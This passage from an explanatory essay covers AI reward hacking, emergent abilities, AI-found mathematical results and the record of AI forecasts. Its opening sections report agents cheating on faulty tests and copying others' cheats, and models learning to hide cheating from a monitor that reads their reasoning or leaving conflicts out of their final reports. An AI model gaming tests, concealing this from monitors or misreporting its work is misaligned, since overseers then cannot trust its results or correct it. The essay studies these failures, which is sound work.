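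Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading either. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 per cent) went on to cheat. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm a rejected candidate leaves no copies, but agents can copy anything they can read. A check like Vesper's must therefore also keep flagged programs out of any shared record. Vesper does this by storing only the programs that pass.

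Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. The method clearly matters, because every honest solution failed the faulty test and many agents copied rejected cheats. The figure of 94 per cent applies to agents given a broken test and a record that marked cheats as accepted, and is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The first cheats in those teams came from the agents themselves, a third of whom cheated while the record was still empty. The habit carried over within a conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent.

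### Penalties that favour concealment

Developers can also penalise cheating during training, but a penalty applies only to what they detect. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) sets out the problem in a simple model. An honest success or an undetected cheat earns 1, and a detected cheat loses that reward. The average payoffs from cheating are:

open cheating: 1 − d₀ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

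Here d₀ and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, k is the amount subtracted from both payoffs, and c is the further amount subtracted for concealment. Suppose that k and c are both 0.05. Without a penalty, the payoff is 0.95 for open cheating and 0.90 for concealed cheating, so training favours open cheating. If the developer then penalises the cheating it detects, and detects 90 per cent of open cheating but only 30 per cent of concealed cheating, the payoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.60. On a task the model can't solve, where giving up earns nothing, training now favours concealed cheating. Giving up would become the better choice only if the developer detected more than 90 per cent of concealed cheating.

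Larger fines help only if the monitor is accurate enough. A fine of F lowers the expected payoff of concealed cheating by d_K × F, where d_K is the rate at which the monitor detects it, but it also lowers the expected payoff of honest behaviour by f × F, where f is the rate of false alarms. If f is as high as d_K, no fine is large enough. *Fixed or just hidden?* finds that removing the reward for cheating works better, because concealed cheating then only lowers the agent's payoff, whether or not anyone detects it. Repairing a faulty test removes that reward. Rewarding agents for reporting the fault can also work.

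The same thing happened in Ofria's experiment, where the test deleted only the improvements it could detect. Vaid cites similar evidence from language models, a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

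This argument is compatible with the chess and proof experiments, because it concerns what training rewards, while the experiments changed the instructions given to a model that had already been trained. In the chess test, the model lost every game after the definition was added, so it does seem to have stopped using the engine. But a model that training had pushed toward concealed cheating might respond to a clear rule by hiding its violations better, and the number of detected violations would fall in that case too.

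Current models don't consistently hide what they do. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. About 51 per cent of final reports from runs with cheating mentioned the conflict, compared with about 83 per cent from honest runs. Versions that cheated less were more likely to mention it.

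## Abilities and solutions that nobody expected

The boat that circled a lagoon and the robot that walked on its elbows both found unforeseen ways to raise a score their designers had chosen. A system can also develop an ability that its designers did not score. Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts text, but some models could also translate or solve problems in several steps after seeing a few examples.

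A researcher can look for unexpected solutions among the candidates that score best, while an unrequested ability may stay hidden until someone thinks to test for it. The distinction isn't sharp, though. A model that can add is slightly better at predicting text that contains sums, so pretraining rewards addition a little even though nobody specified it as a goal.

### An alien face that became a car

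In 1982 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation for a feature that evolved for one function, or for none, and later took on a new one. Feathers are the usual example, because they probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly.

Kenneth Stanley bred an image of a car from an alien face on Picbreeder. A Picbreeder genome is a small network that calculates the colour of each point in an image from its position. The alien's network could already draw two matching round shapes side by side, so mutations only had to move the eyes down to turn them into wheels. A search that scored each image by its resemblance to a car might well have discarded the face.

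One anecdote can't show that reuse matters in general. The EQU experiment in Avida is better evidence because its rewards for simpler functions kept useful pieces of code in the population, where mutations could then build EQU from them.

Exaptation is hard to forecast because it is difficult to infer a part's new function from its old one. But parts have to exist before they can be reused, so the order in which abilities appear may be more predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models reached fixed levels of accuracy on various tasks during pretraining. Models usually learned separate skills before tasks that combined them. The order was also similar between models, with a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order.

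They then used the models' internal representations to predict progress on simple combined tasks they had not yet tested. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. This method can only predict progress on combined tasks that someone has already thought of, and nobody looking at the alien face had thought of a car.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

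Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On a typical task of this kind, models do no better than chance up to a certain size, then improve quickly. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities.

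Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric may create the jump. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The same models can improve smoothly on a more gradual measure, such as the probability they give to each correct word.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

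| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answers right | Chance of no right answers in a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | Almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | Almost 0 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises steadily with its size, the share of multi-step questions it answers correctly stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 60 per cent of steps right will often fail every question on a test of 100 ten-step questions, but it would get about 60 right on a test of 10,000.

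The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. Even a smooth curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because small errors per step compound. Someone who predicts an accuracy of 0.90 per step when the true figure will be 0.95 will forecast 35 per cent for the whole task instead of 60.

Other researchers object that the smoother measures may not track the ability in question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so a measure that counts edits gives it nearly full credit, although the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this kind of measure correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task.

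Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that ignores the question and is always certain of the first option averages 1.5. A model that also ignores the question but gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is twice as good.

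Wei's team had also tried measures that give partial credit. On the three tasks they checked, the ability still seemed to appear suddenly under every measure. So all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, as the ten-step example shows, but it probably doesn't explain every reported jump.

### Forecasts from training loss and smaller models

Du and colleagues compared models' abilities with their pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, instead of with their size. They argue that abilities follow loss more closely, and that some appear once the loss falls below a threshold. This helps forecasters because loss is fairly predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes formulas from 2025 that convert the loss on one dataset into the loss on another. They held up for models trained with about twenty times as much computation as those used to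 fit them. But a forecaster also needs to know the threshold, which can't be found from the loss curve alone.

One way to look for it is to give small models extra training on the task. The jump then appears in smaller models, where researchers can measure it and estimate when larger models will improve without the extra training.

Small models are also useful for choosing training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. With measures based on the probability of the right answer, results on five common benchmarks were more than 80 per cent predictable from models that used 0.01 per cent of the target model's computation. However, choosing between collections of text is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear, and all five benchmarks already existed.

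### Move 37 and the cap sets

In games and mathematics, the goal is usually clear in advance, and people are surprised by how a system reaches it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it made a "shoulder hit", a diagonal approach to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, project leader David Silver recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now an accepted part of Go.

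AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver said that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for patterns of its own, which leading players now use. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need human knowledge to find good strategies or to improve on the human patterns.

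FunSearch's best-known result was also a valid solution that nobody expected. It was a cap set, which is a set of grid points with no three on a line. The grid has three positions in each dimension, and lines can wrap around its edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸, or 6,561, points. The largest known cap set in that grid had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512 in 2023.

A computer can check such a set very quickly. For any two points, exactly one third point would complete a line, so the computer only has to look up whether that point is in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. FunSearch exploited its evaluators in other ways, but an invalid set is easy to reject.

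### A proof built on a new code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

Proofs in this area often use codes, which are ways of writing out a proposed solution with so much redundancy that a few random checks are likely to expose an error. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction, and that this code was neither of two established ones, the long code and the short code. She found the paper almost impossible to read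 without AI help and still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. A computer has checked the proof, so its strangeness is not a reason to doubt it.

The proof did not surprise everyone in the field. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists had heard rumours of it and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. But many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. Another result in the release, on building quantum operations with the help of an ordinary lookup function, was the opposite of what most experts had expected. Those experts included Aaronson, who had helped pose the problem in 2007.

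Some of the other proofs reused existing tools in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. He found it in the solutions to two problems that he said could hardly be further apart. This resembles exaptation, except that the model could draw on a written record of the technique.

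### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Evolutionary searches usually produce objects, such as a circuit or a set of points, rather than general arguments. By analogy, AI might do best on conjectures that a single counterexample can refute. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning.

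djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this idea by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples. The two counts may overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

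Most of AI's results are therefore not counterexamples. But we can't tell from these shares whether AI is better at refuting conjectures than at proving them, because we would also need to know how many of the conjectures it tried were false. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9 per cent. If counterexamples could have settled 10 per cent of the 4,000, the model succeeded on 78 of those 400 problems (20 per cent) and on 294 of the other 3,600 (8 per cent). If counterexamples could have settled half of them, its success rate was lower on those problems (4 per cent) than on the rest (15 per cent).

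The comparison with human results partly addresses this problem because people also work on a mix of true and false conjectures. It provides no evidence that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do.

### The record of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. The table shows some of them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do a software task that the best model completes 80 per cent of the time.

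| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
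| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but did not expect a score of 97 per cent until 2030.

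He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also wrongly expected scores to rise by the same number of points in each period. Suppose a score starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4 per cent, and a forecaster who expects another 2 points every six months will predict 10 per cent at the end of the second year, when the true figure will be 32 per cent.

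The misses are not independent, because a general acceleration in AI would affect most of these measures at once. Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.

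Even short-range forecasts have been difficult. In January 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that this length, called the time horizon, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model that reached about 12 hours and was released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. At that rate the time horizon would double every two months, compared with a little more than six months on the long-run trend. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with anything from almost no progress to an enormous jump.

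### Would the seven features have helped?

The features that seemed to predict evolutionary surprises would have been little help with these forecasts, because those features stayed the same while the models improved. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the best result on FrontierMath rose from 40 to 94 per cent, though it was still the same kind of test and its score was no more or less complete. Forecasters needed to know how quickly the models were improving.

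One of the features could even have made a forecast worse. Solutions that do well on tests that never change often fail elsewhere, so there is reason to doubt that high benchmark scores will carry over to new problems. Todd similarly thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

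The features are more useful for predicting whether a surprise will be an exploit. The rules of Go and the check on cap sets leave few ways to score well without achieving the goal, whereas GenProg's tests left many. Computer-checked proofs are also hard to fake, though a proof could still be of the wrong statement. OpenAI's October result concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers, and the statement it proves is only nine lines long, so people can easily inspect it.

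Partial results on a problem may be a better warning that a solution is near. The Riemann hypothesis places certain zeros of the zeta function on a single line, and the October result was that none of them is more than 3/8 away from it. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that on the evening of 19 November someone asked him whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years off. He mentioned the October result and answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Alpöge's proof was in the news the next morning. But the October result had itself been a surprise. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined anyone would prove it without also proving the whole hypothesis.
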